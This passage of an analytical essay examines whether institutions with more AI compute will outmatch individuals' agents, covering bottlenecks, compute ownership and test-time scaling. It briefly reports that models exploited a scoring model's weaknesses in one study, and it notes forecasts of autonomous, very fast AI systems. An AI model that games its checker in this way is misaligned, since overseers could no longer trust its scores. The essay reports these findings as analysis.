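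Ord counts an hour as the work a person would do in an hour, which an agent might finish in minutes. At $5 an hour, the $240 buys a little over one working week, and the billion dollars buys about 100,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. An AI lab may have far more labour available than that. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers on tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

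The price also depends on the length of the task. Ord puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour for tasks that take two hours. At that rate, a single two-hour task would use up the individual's $240, and the agent would fail about half the time. Ord cautions that the data may overstate the cost of OpenAI's models. He also sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as agents improve, but Redwood Research, in a reply, found no increase relative to human costs across successive frontier models.

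A company doesn't normally spend its whole budget on one opponent. If it had 4.2 million customers and all of them had a dispute with it in the same year, its billion dollars would pay for about 48 hours on each dispute, the same as each customer has. If only 1% of them did, the money would pay for 4,800 hours on each.

The example leaves out what the extra hours achieve. If a good rent application takes three hours, 48 hours is plenty, and the landlord's ten-thousandth hour on the same case may add nothing. The landlord could spend the extra hours on something else, such as finding the next building to buy.

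## The case that law and human bottlenecks matter more than compute

An agent can find the next building for a landlord to buy, but the purchase also takes a willing seller, a surveyor who can get inside and a lender who approves the loan. More agents won't make these people much faster, so a landlord with ten thousand agents may wait almost as long for the keys as one with ten. Some people think many conflicts between individuals and institutions are like this, because compute is only one of several inputs and often isn't the scarce one.

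### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit. It carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps less than people expect. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Suppose a job takes 100 days and AI does 60 days' worth of it ten times as fast. That part now takes 6 days and the rest still takes 40, so the job takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

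Suppose AI makes its part of the job 10 times as fast for an individual and, with far more compute, 10,000 times as fast for an institution.

| Share of the job AI speeds up | Individual's speed-up | Institution's speed-up | Institution's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.05 times |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 | 10.8 times |
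| 100% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |

When 40% of the job has to wait for something other than AI, a thousandfold lead on the AI part leaves the institution only 15% faster overall. Its overall lead grows quickly once AI handles more than about 90% of the job.

The formula covers only the time to finish one job. It leaves out the quality of the work and the ability to run many jobs at once, as a landlord can with 4,000 disputes. But the table overstates the institution's speed advantage, because a thousand times more compute rarely makes a task a thousand times faster.

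### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. (Kapoor also co-wrote the paper on agent advocates.) They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. One of their main arguments is that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is the ability to do a task well, and power is the ability to change what happens in the world.

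They restated the thesis that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. AI affects society when people deploy it, and many steps come between a more capable model and any such effect. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His main example is software. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work before AI, and AI is reducing the time they take. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other parts may even be growing as code gets easier to produce. If they grew by a quarter,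 the speed-up would fall to 1.2 times.

He also describes how factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took about 40 years. Even ten times as much electricity would not have removed the need for these changes.

Unreliable agents create another bottleneck. Narayanan reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time and recognising one's own mistakes. This probably constrains an institution more than an individual. A tenant can read everything her one agent writes, but a company with 10,000 agents has to hire people to check them or accept the errors.

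### Limits on returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he also thinks intelligence has limits. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. Amodei suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs out first.

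*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

- experiments take real time
- some problems need data that nobody has yet
- some systems are too complex to predict
- people may resist a change, or the process may require them
- physical laws set hard limits

The first of these slows drug development. According to Narayanan, clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. If the laboratory work took four years and the trials took ten, instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. In the rent dispute, the main limits are data on actual rents and the tribunal's time.

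Amodei believes these limits are real but doesn't find them especially reassuring, because he thinks intelligence will find ways around many of them over time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks, he keeps his earlier definition of "powerful AI", which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Lockwood quotes him as writing there that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor autonomously.

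### What compute cannot buy

More compute doesn't directly provide some of the things that decide conflicts. A company with 200 million agent-hours has no vote in a national election. It also can't give itself legal standing, the right to bring a particular case, which usually requires a personal stake in the outcome. David could challenge his rent because he was the tenant, and nobody with a better agent could have done it for him without his permission.

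Some actions need a judge's signature. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in an interview with Persuasion that the US government can't wiretap his phone without a warrant, except in extraordinary circumstances. An agency with enough compute to transcribe every call in the country would still need the warrant. Physical access can also depend on an official. An English landlord who wins a possession order still needs a bailiff to evict a tenant who refuses to leave.

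The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He notes that physicists don't run the world. An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and a much cleverer person who gave the same orders would not be obeyed.

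Of the things on this list, only votes are spread evenly on purpose. The landlord owns the building, and Laura Mack's landlord also had a court ruling. If everyone has a cheap agent, whoever holds the scarce input may gain the most, and that will often be the institution.

The law can also stop help from reaching the weaker side. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a form that New York created for people sued by debt collectors. People fill it in by ticking boxes, but one box asks whether they want to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from the state's rules against practising law without a licence. A judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order. An AI could explain laches for pennies, but the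 same rules might stop its provider from offering that help, and more compute wouldn't change that.

### Getting around the bottlenecks

One good reply from people who think power follows compute is that institutions can use AI to influence whoever controls the scarce resource. A company that can't buy votes can still write to voters. At $5 an agent-hour, five minutes of individual research and writing for each of 70,000 voters in a British constituency would cost about $29,000. Someone with $240 a year to spend on AI could reach 576 of them.

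Whether such messages would work is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But even if they are right, a lot of influence doesn't require getting people to act against their interests. A planning officer choosing between two reasonable applications isn't acting against hers by approving either one. And no team of trained persuaders could afford to study 70,000 voters one by one.

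The other reply is that people can automate the bottlenecks away. In the table, this moves a contest from the 60% row to the 99% row, and the institution's lead grows from 1.15 times to nearly 11 times with the same compute gap. Curl and colleagues give several examples of how this could happen in law. Some American courts have responded to a flood of debt cases with "judgeless courtrooms" and lax rules of evidence. Courts in Brazil use AI to help resolve cases. Some scholars want to let AI decide arbitrations, the private hearings that companies often impose on customers through contracts they can't negotiate. Curl and colleagues see advantages in AI arbitration if both parties freely choose it, but a customer who has to accept the contract to get a phone has little choice.

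Commercial competition could remove human bottlenecks too. Dwarkesh himself expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition. One of his readers added that AIs can communicate with each other much more easily than with people. A firm staffed by AIs would need less of the trust that large groups of people need to cooperate, but it would still need customers, suppliers and courts to deal with it.

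A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* similarly doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of Amodei's limits. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi disagree with the grander versions of this argument. In a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock the idea of AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. But a bottleneck can disappear while the institution remains, as when a housing office stops reading the forms itself.

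Narayanan agrees that many of the barriers will eventually fall. Even without better models, he expects regulation, missing expertise and the difficulty of integrating AI into existing systems to gradually become less of an obstacle over a couple of decades. He and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

It therefore matters why each bottleneck exists. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and nobody can change that. But courts have human judges because people want them, and people could change their minds. Some of these choices are harder to reverse than others. Curl and colleagues think Article III of the US Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, probably requires human judges, so replacing them might take a constitutional amendment. A manager could end human review of benefit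 claims in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep some limits deliberately, and describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. Taken only as a prediction, their view implies that these limits will protect individuals for a few decades at most.

### Rules and rivals

Zuckerberg hopes that people and institutions with competing interests will check each other. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* replies that people design democratic checks and balances, using constitutions, due process and enforceable rights, and that having several powerful actors isn't enough to create them. Without these safeguards, rivals may balance each other, but they may also collude or capture the regulator.

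Competition also protects a bystander only when doing so happens to serve a competitor's interests. Two rival landlords may keep each other's rents down because each wants tenants, but neither has any reason to stop the other from changing a tenant's locks. A law against changing the locks gives the tenant a claim whether or not the landlords compete. Giving a landlord and tenant the same software wouldn't replace that law because, as Serious Insights points out, the same software wouldn't equalise money, time, evidence or legal standing.

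Legal rules also depend on rival centers of power. A court has no army, and its orders work because officials carry them out and because other people can put pressure on officials who refuse. If one company or ministry controlled the police, the press and the courts' computers, the tenant would still have legal rights, but they would offer much less protection. Kulveit's citizen-aligned state would need rivals for the same reason.

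New rules also take a long time to make. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that decades of accumulated veto points have weakened the US government's ability to act. The same veto points would slow both a company that wanted to abolish tenants' rights and a legislature that wanted to protect tenants from the company's agents. They make existing rules hard to change, which is good for an English tenant who can apply to a tribunal for £47 but bad for a tenant somewhere without one.

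### Where the gap should matter

If this view is right, a compute gap should matter little where an official decides from a few pages of evidence, where each person gets one vote, or where an action needs a warrant, but it should matter a lot where software can complete the whole job without anyone's permission. Hacking is the clearest case because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Their argument about slow economic change therefore doesn't carry over to attacks. For those, they rely on defenders being able to use the same tools and on society investing in its defences.

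Extra compute could also matter more at some stages of a dispute than at others. It might help a large landlord little at the tribunal but much more beforehand, when its agents choose which of 4,000 tenants to send a rent increase to and estimate how much each is likely to accept without a challenge. Tribunals could reduce the advantage at the hearing stage by limiting how much each side may file. The view that law and human bottlenecks matter more than compute should hold best under a strict page limit, so it would be wrong about that setting if landlords with more compute still won far more often there with similar evidence and equally strong cases.

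## How the world's AI compute is divided

A landlord that wanted more compute than its tenants had would normally rent it, most likely from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the largest companies that rent out data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that these three, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or roughly 5 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

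Companies rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers mostly from financial figures. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides between them, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against each company's total spending on buildings and equipment. For example, the analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips while expanding quickly in AI. This seemed wrong to Epoch AI, so it raised the share to about 13%. It counts Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design themselves.

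The 71% figure is therefore a careful estimate that could easily be a few points off. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The rise is similar in both estimates, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, mainly from the companies above. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only part of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips. The last column divides each figure by 16 million, a rough estimate of the H100-equivalents in operation at the time.

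| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

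Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million. The 16 million figure is uncertain because chips take weeks or months to install after a company buys them, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and 6.1 million would be 51% of that. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, so the five labs probably used less than half.

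A lot of the remaining compute has little to do with personal agents or their opponents. About half of Google's serves its cloud business, including outside customers, and Meta uses perhaps half of its own to choose the posts and adverts that people see. (Anyone scrolling through Instagram is already on the other side of a good deal of compute.)

Goodman worries about who owns compute, and Kulveit about who uses it. Use can shift much faster than ownership, because a company with enough money can rent a very large amount of compute without owning any chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the two.

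Compute use may also become more concentrated. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and pass 80% within five years. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, so growth could slow well before then.

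### Countries and governments

The five largest owners are all American. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. That is about 6% of the world's total. The Times relied partly on Epoch AI, so its figure is not an independent check on the others.

These figures classify compute by where the company that owns it is based. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that American companies often build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent compute outside China. It leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls, so the 6% may be too low.

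Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts a related measure, the compute developers used to train notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. A tenant in England with a hosted agent is probably using an American or Chinese model, even if it runs on chips in Britain.

Government ownership is harder to estimate, but the company figures limit how large it can be. If five American companies own 71% of AI compute and Chinese companies own 6%, governments share the remaining 23% with SpaceXAI, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and thousands of smaller buyers. So Google probably owns more than all the governments outside China combined. Secret purchases by some agencies wouldn't change this, because the estimates start from what the chipmakers sold. China is less clear, because the state doesn't own its companies' chips but has a lot of power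 over those companies.

This complicates Zuckerberg's plan for the police and the military to have more compute than the people they guard against. Most governments would have to rent it from a few companies, which might have more compute than the governments do. Unlike other customers, though, a government can pass laws about those companies' chips, so its advantage over a citizen may depend more on that authority than on the compute it owns.

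### An equal share

If everyone in the world had an equal share of the 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be one for every 410 people:

8.2 billion people ÷ 20 million = 410

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Each person's share is therefore about 4.8 trillion operations a second. That share should be growing, because Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate during 2026, it would reach 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, or one for every 164 people.

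An equal share, one 410th of a chip for a year, is the same as a whole chip for about 21 hours. On long contracts in August 2025, an H100-equivalent rented for roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, so a year's share would have cost about $30. Prices have risen since, perhaps by 30%, but a $20-a-month AI subscription still costs several times as much as an equal share. Although part of the subscription pays for training, staff and profit, many subscribers may already be using more than an equal share.

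The gap comes from the other end of the distribution. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are the equal shares of about 2 billion people.

### Phones and gaming cards

Consumer devices look strong by the same measure. Apple rates the AI processor in recent iPhones at 35 trillion operations a second, seven times an equal share. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, can do about 840 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or more than 170 equal shares.

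A billion phones like that would add up to nearly 18 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as all the AI chips in data centres. Ten million of the gaming cards would add another 4 million. On these figures, individuals would already own about half of the world's AI compute.

A device's peak speed is a poor guide to how well it can run a language model, because the model first has to fit in memory. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common way to compress a model, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes. That fits on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes, but not on a phone with 8. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) ranked as the most capable open model in May 2026, has a trillion parameters. With the same compression, it would need 500 gigabytes, or sixteen of those gaming cards, just to hold its parameters, and more to process any text.

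The device also has to move those parameters from its memory to its processor every time the model writes a token. This sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. The gaming card's memory delivers about 1.8 trillion bytes per second, so if a 30-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, the card can generate at most 120 tokens a second, although its processor could do the arithmetic for 14,000. A single user therefore gets less than 1% of the card's rated speed, because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

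A data centre wastes much less by batching, which means running many users' requests at the same time. The chips read each parameter once and use it for everybody's next token. Epoch AI models this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. If *B* users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the rack needs roughly

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Reading the parameters takes 869 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. A single user would keep the whole rack busy for about 870 milliseconds. With 869 users, the rack would need about 1,300 milliseconds, so it would write 869 times as much text in 1.5 times as long. Real racks are slower, and longer requests reduce the benefit of sharing. At 25,000 tokens per request, the benefit stops growing at about 130 users. A tenant with a card at home processes only one request at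 a time, so they don't get this benefit.

Finally, home devices are idle most of the time, and a phone that ran its AI processor constantly would get hot and drain its battery. If a billion phones each ran at full speed for ten minutes a day, they would do as much work as about 120,000 H100s running day and night. That is less than 1% of the data centres' computing capacity. Linking people's computers might put more of their idle time to use, if the connections were fast enough.

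### What runs at home

Home computers can still run AI agents. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters designed to run agents on people's own devices. Sunnetci (2026) reports that it works on a Mac or PC with one consumer graphics card and can carry out multi-step tasks without an internet connection.

This could be more useful to the tenant in the rent dispute than its speed suggests. The agent could read her tenancy agreement and years of messages without sending them to anyone. No provider could raise its price or close her account, which would answer much of Goodman's objection for as long as she was happy with that model. Her model would have to be smaller than the best ones in data centres, and open models generally come out some time after the closed ones they match. A suitable graphics card also costs far more than £47.

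A slow agent may still be fine for her. At 30 tokens a second, well below the card's limit, it could write a 3,000-token rent application in under two minutes. The card's limitations matter more if the agent has to search thousands of pages, or if the landlord can assign many agents to her case.

### How many agents at once

Epoch AI also estimated how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 8 million H100-equivalents. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens. For requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the figure falls to 6 billion. For requests of 128,000 tokens, closer to what an agent sends in the middle of a long job, it falls to 500 million.

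Suppose an agent writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that a person waiting for an answer finds acceptable. Dividing by 35 and then by 8 million gives about 71 agents per H100-equivalent on the short requests, 21 on the medium ones and 1.8 on the long ones. The table assumes other chips do equally well.

| Compute running agents | 8,000-token requests | 25,000-token requests | 128,000-token requests |
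| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7.1 million | 2.1 million | 180,000 |
| OpenAI's inference compute, about 870,000 | 62 million | 19 million | 1.6 million |
| All of Google's operating compute, about 3.4 million | 240 million | 73 million | 6.1 million |

If everyone in the world shared the 8 million H100-equivalents equally, each person could run one agent for about 100 minutes a day on short requests, or two and a half minutes on long ones.

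An earlier estimate by Epoch AI is a partial check on the table's range of agents per H100-equivalent. To reach its figure of 7 million digital workers, Epoch calculated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, using 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is 220 million tokens a second, enough for 6.3 million agents at 35 tokens a second each, or 13 agents per H100-equivalent, which is well inside the range. Epoch based its calculation partly on how many messages people were sending to ChatGPT.

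The table's biggest weakness is its choice of model. OpenAI's best models are probably much larger than Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token, though some of that price was profit. Dividing the agent counts by 7.5 would still leave OpenAI with about 200,000 agents on the longest requests.

But OpenAI already uses those chips to serve around a billion people, so it couldn't run 200,000 agents against one opponent without taking chips away from paying customers. A landlord would also have to outbid other customers for every agent it rented.

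An owner can use the same compute to make each agent faster instead of running more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Running them would take only 6% of the company's compute. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains that may not happen. If they did, a tenant's agent could face an opponent that does a week's thinking in under four hours.

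## What more compute buys on a single task

A large compute budget helps far more on some tasks than on others, even when there is no opponent. A model can check in a few seconds whether a rent notice gives enough days' warning, and more time won't improve its answer. An unsolved problem in mathematics might take a thousand failed attempts before one works.

There are four main ways to spend more compute on one task. The simplest is longer reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering and can go back to correct mistakes. Another is to attempt the task many times from scratch, which works because a model's output is partly random, so the attempts take different routes. A third is to search using a checker, a program that scores half-finished attempts to determine which ones the model continues. The fourth is to use a team of agents, which can divide the work or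 criticise each other's answers.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a vote among shorter attempts run in parallel on competition maths problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the parallel attempts could reach it 1.6 times as fast. Someone who pays by the token would therefore choose longer reasoning, while someone with a deadline and plenty of chips might choose parallel attempts.

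### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
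| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A thousand attempts help more than ten mainly on tasks that are hard but solvable for the model. If the model gets a task right half the time, someone who can run ten attempts does practically as well as someone who can run a thousand, and if it can't do the task at all, neither succeeds.

The formula also gives the difficulty at which a budget helps most. The gain over a single attempt, (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*k*, is largest when *p* is about 23% for ten attempts, about 4.5% for 100, and about 0.7% for 1,000. At 4.5%, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to 99%. Larger budgets are therefore most useful on tasks that an agent would usually fail with a smaller one.

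In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model try to fix real software bugs, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. A much smaller model solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models solved none of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

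The chance of success on a single attempt, *p*, differs from problem to problem. If it had been 15.9% for every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, and they didn't. A model that solves 2% of problems on average might have a 2% chance on each, or it might always solve one in fifty and never solve the rest. A hundred attempts would solve 87% of the problems in the first case and still 2% in the second.

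Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's older GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of a set of very hard maths problems in each of two runs, and 17% across both runs combined. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs together should have solved about 24%. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open research problem that three models from early 2026 could solve "at least some of the time", so a researcher whose first attempt failed would have had a good reason to pay for another.

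### Finding the right answer

The formula counts a success if any attempt is right, so it assumes that someone can identify the right one. Software tests often make this possible, at least roughly. Many other tasks have no such test, so extra attempts at them are worth much less.

Brown and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts help on maths word problems. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.44%. They then chose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions, either by taking the most common answer or by using a model trained to score answers. With these methods, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly by less than one percentage point at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

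Voting has a limit because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick the wrong answer, which makes it less reliable than a single attempt. If the right answer had been the most common, even at 30%, the vote would almost always have found it.

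*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. The chance that at least one copy was right rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the questions. Voting among copies that answered directly captured almost none of that gain. When each copy could read the others' answers and revise its own, accuracy on primary-school maths rose by 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 with 29. Much of that improvement probably came from a second chance to think, since the models first had to answer before explaining their reasoning.

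*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) explains that models also tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. Ten votes for the same answer may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

Averaging has a similar problem when the answer is a number. Suppose advertised rents are £100 a month above the rents that people actually sign for, and estimates by a tenant's agent also vary randomly by about £50. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

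√(100² + 50² ÷ *k*)

If one estimate from a model is off by about £112, the average of a thousand might still be off by £100, because all copies of the model share some of the same errors. On rough numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that shared errors made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

A fairly accurate checker can also fail when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model is right once in a thousand attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the checker would accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. More attempts would increase both numbers in the same proportion, so the share of accepted answers that are right would stay at about 9%.

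Some checkers get worse as people rely on them more heavily. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, first tried a scoring model trained on another model's solutions. Even when they only generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, they got answers that exploited its weaknesses, so they had to train their own scoring model.

### Sixty-eight open problems

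Writing a formal proof is one of the easiest tasks to check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used it to test AI models on 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult.

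Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, and each attempt could use up to $300 of compute and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. (One attempt cost more than a year of the $20-a-month subscription in the earlier example.)

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Astra reached five solutions in total, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

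| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

These extra attempts used different budgets and set-ups, so they give only a rough idea of *p*. On problems 74 and 126, *p* seems close to 1, so a person with a few hundred dollars could do as well as a large company. On 548 and 571, it might be about a third. At that rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed 87% of the time, but a person who could afford only one attempt would probably fail.

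The 56 unsolved problems are harder to interpret because about three attempts at each are too few to distinguish a small chance of success from none. If Astra had a 1% chance on every attempt, there would still be an 18% chance that all 172 attempts failed. A hundred more attempts at one problem, at $500 each, would then cost $50,000 and have a 63% chance of solving it. A large company can afford to take that risk, even though the money would be wasted if the chance of success is really zero.

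At least five of the 56 problems now have solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the full 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra's five were among the 17, so the other 12 came from the remaining 63 problems, only seven of which were outside the group of 56.

It isn't clear how much of this came from a better model and how much from a larger budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results. The benchmark may underestimate what models can do with $300, because it requires models to write their proofs in Lean. One OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that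 the proof relied on.

It also helps to know which problems are worth attempting. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi describes how people tried other models on an earlier set of problems once they knew Astra had solved them. He thinks the results show that those models already had some unused ability to find such proofs, though he still believes Astra was a substantial improvement. If he is right on both points, part of the advantage of a large budget is being able to search hundreds of problems for the few that can be solved. Others can then concentrate their smaller budgets on those.

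### Teams of agents

Sharp and colleagues argue that several modest agents may outperform one better agent, especially if they use different models, tools or roles. The studies they cite mostly support this, though one citation slightly overstates the benefit of adding agents. They cite *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) for the claim that additional agents help more on harder tasks, but in its experiments the gain grew with difficulty only at first, then shrank once the tasks became too hard for the model. The repeated-attempt formula predicts the same rise and fall.

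Similar agents tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič use a formula from statistics for how many independent agents a team of *N* is really worth when each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*:

effective number of agents = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the correlation between agents' errors (*ρ*) is 0.2, thirty agents reduce random error as much as 4.4 independent agents would. The equivalent number can't exceed five, however many agents are added. A landlord that put a thousand copies of one model on a rent dispute might therefore reduce random error only about as much as five independent agents would.

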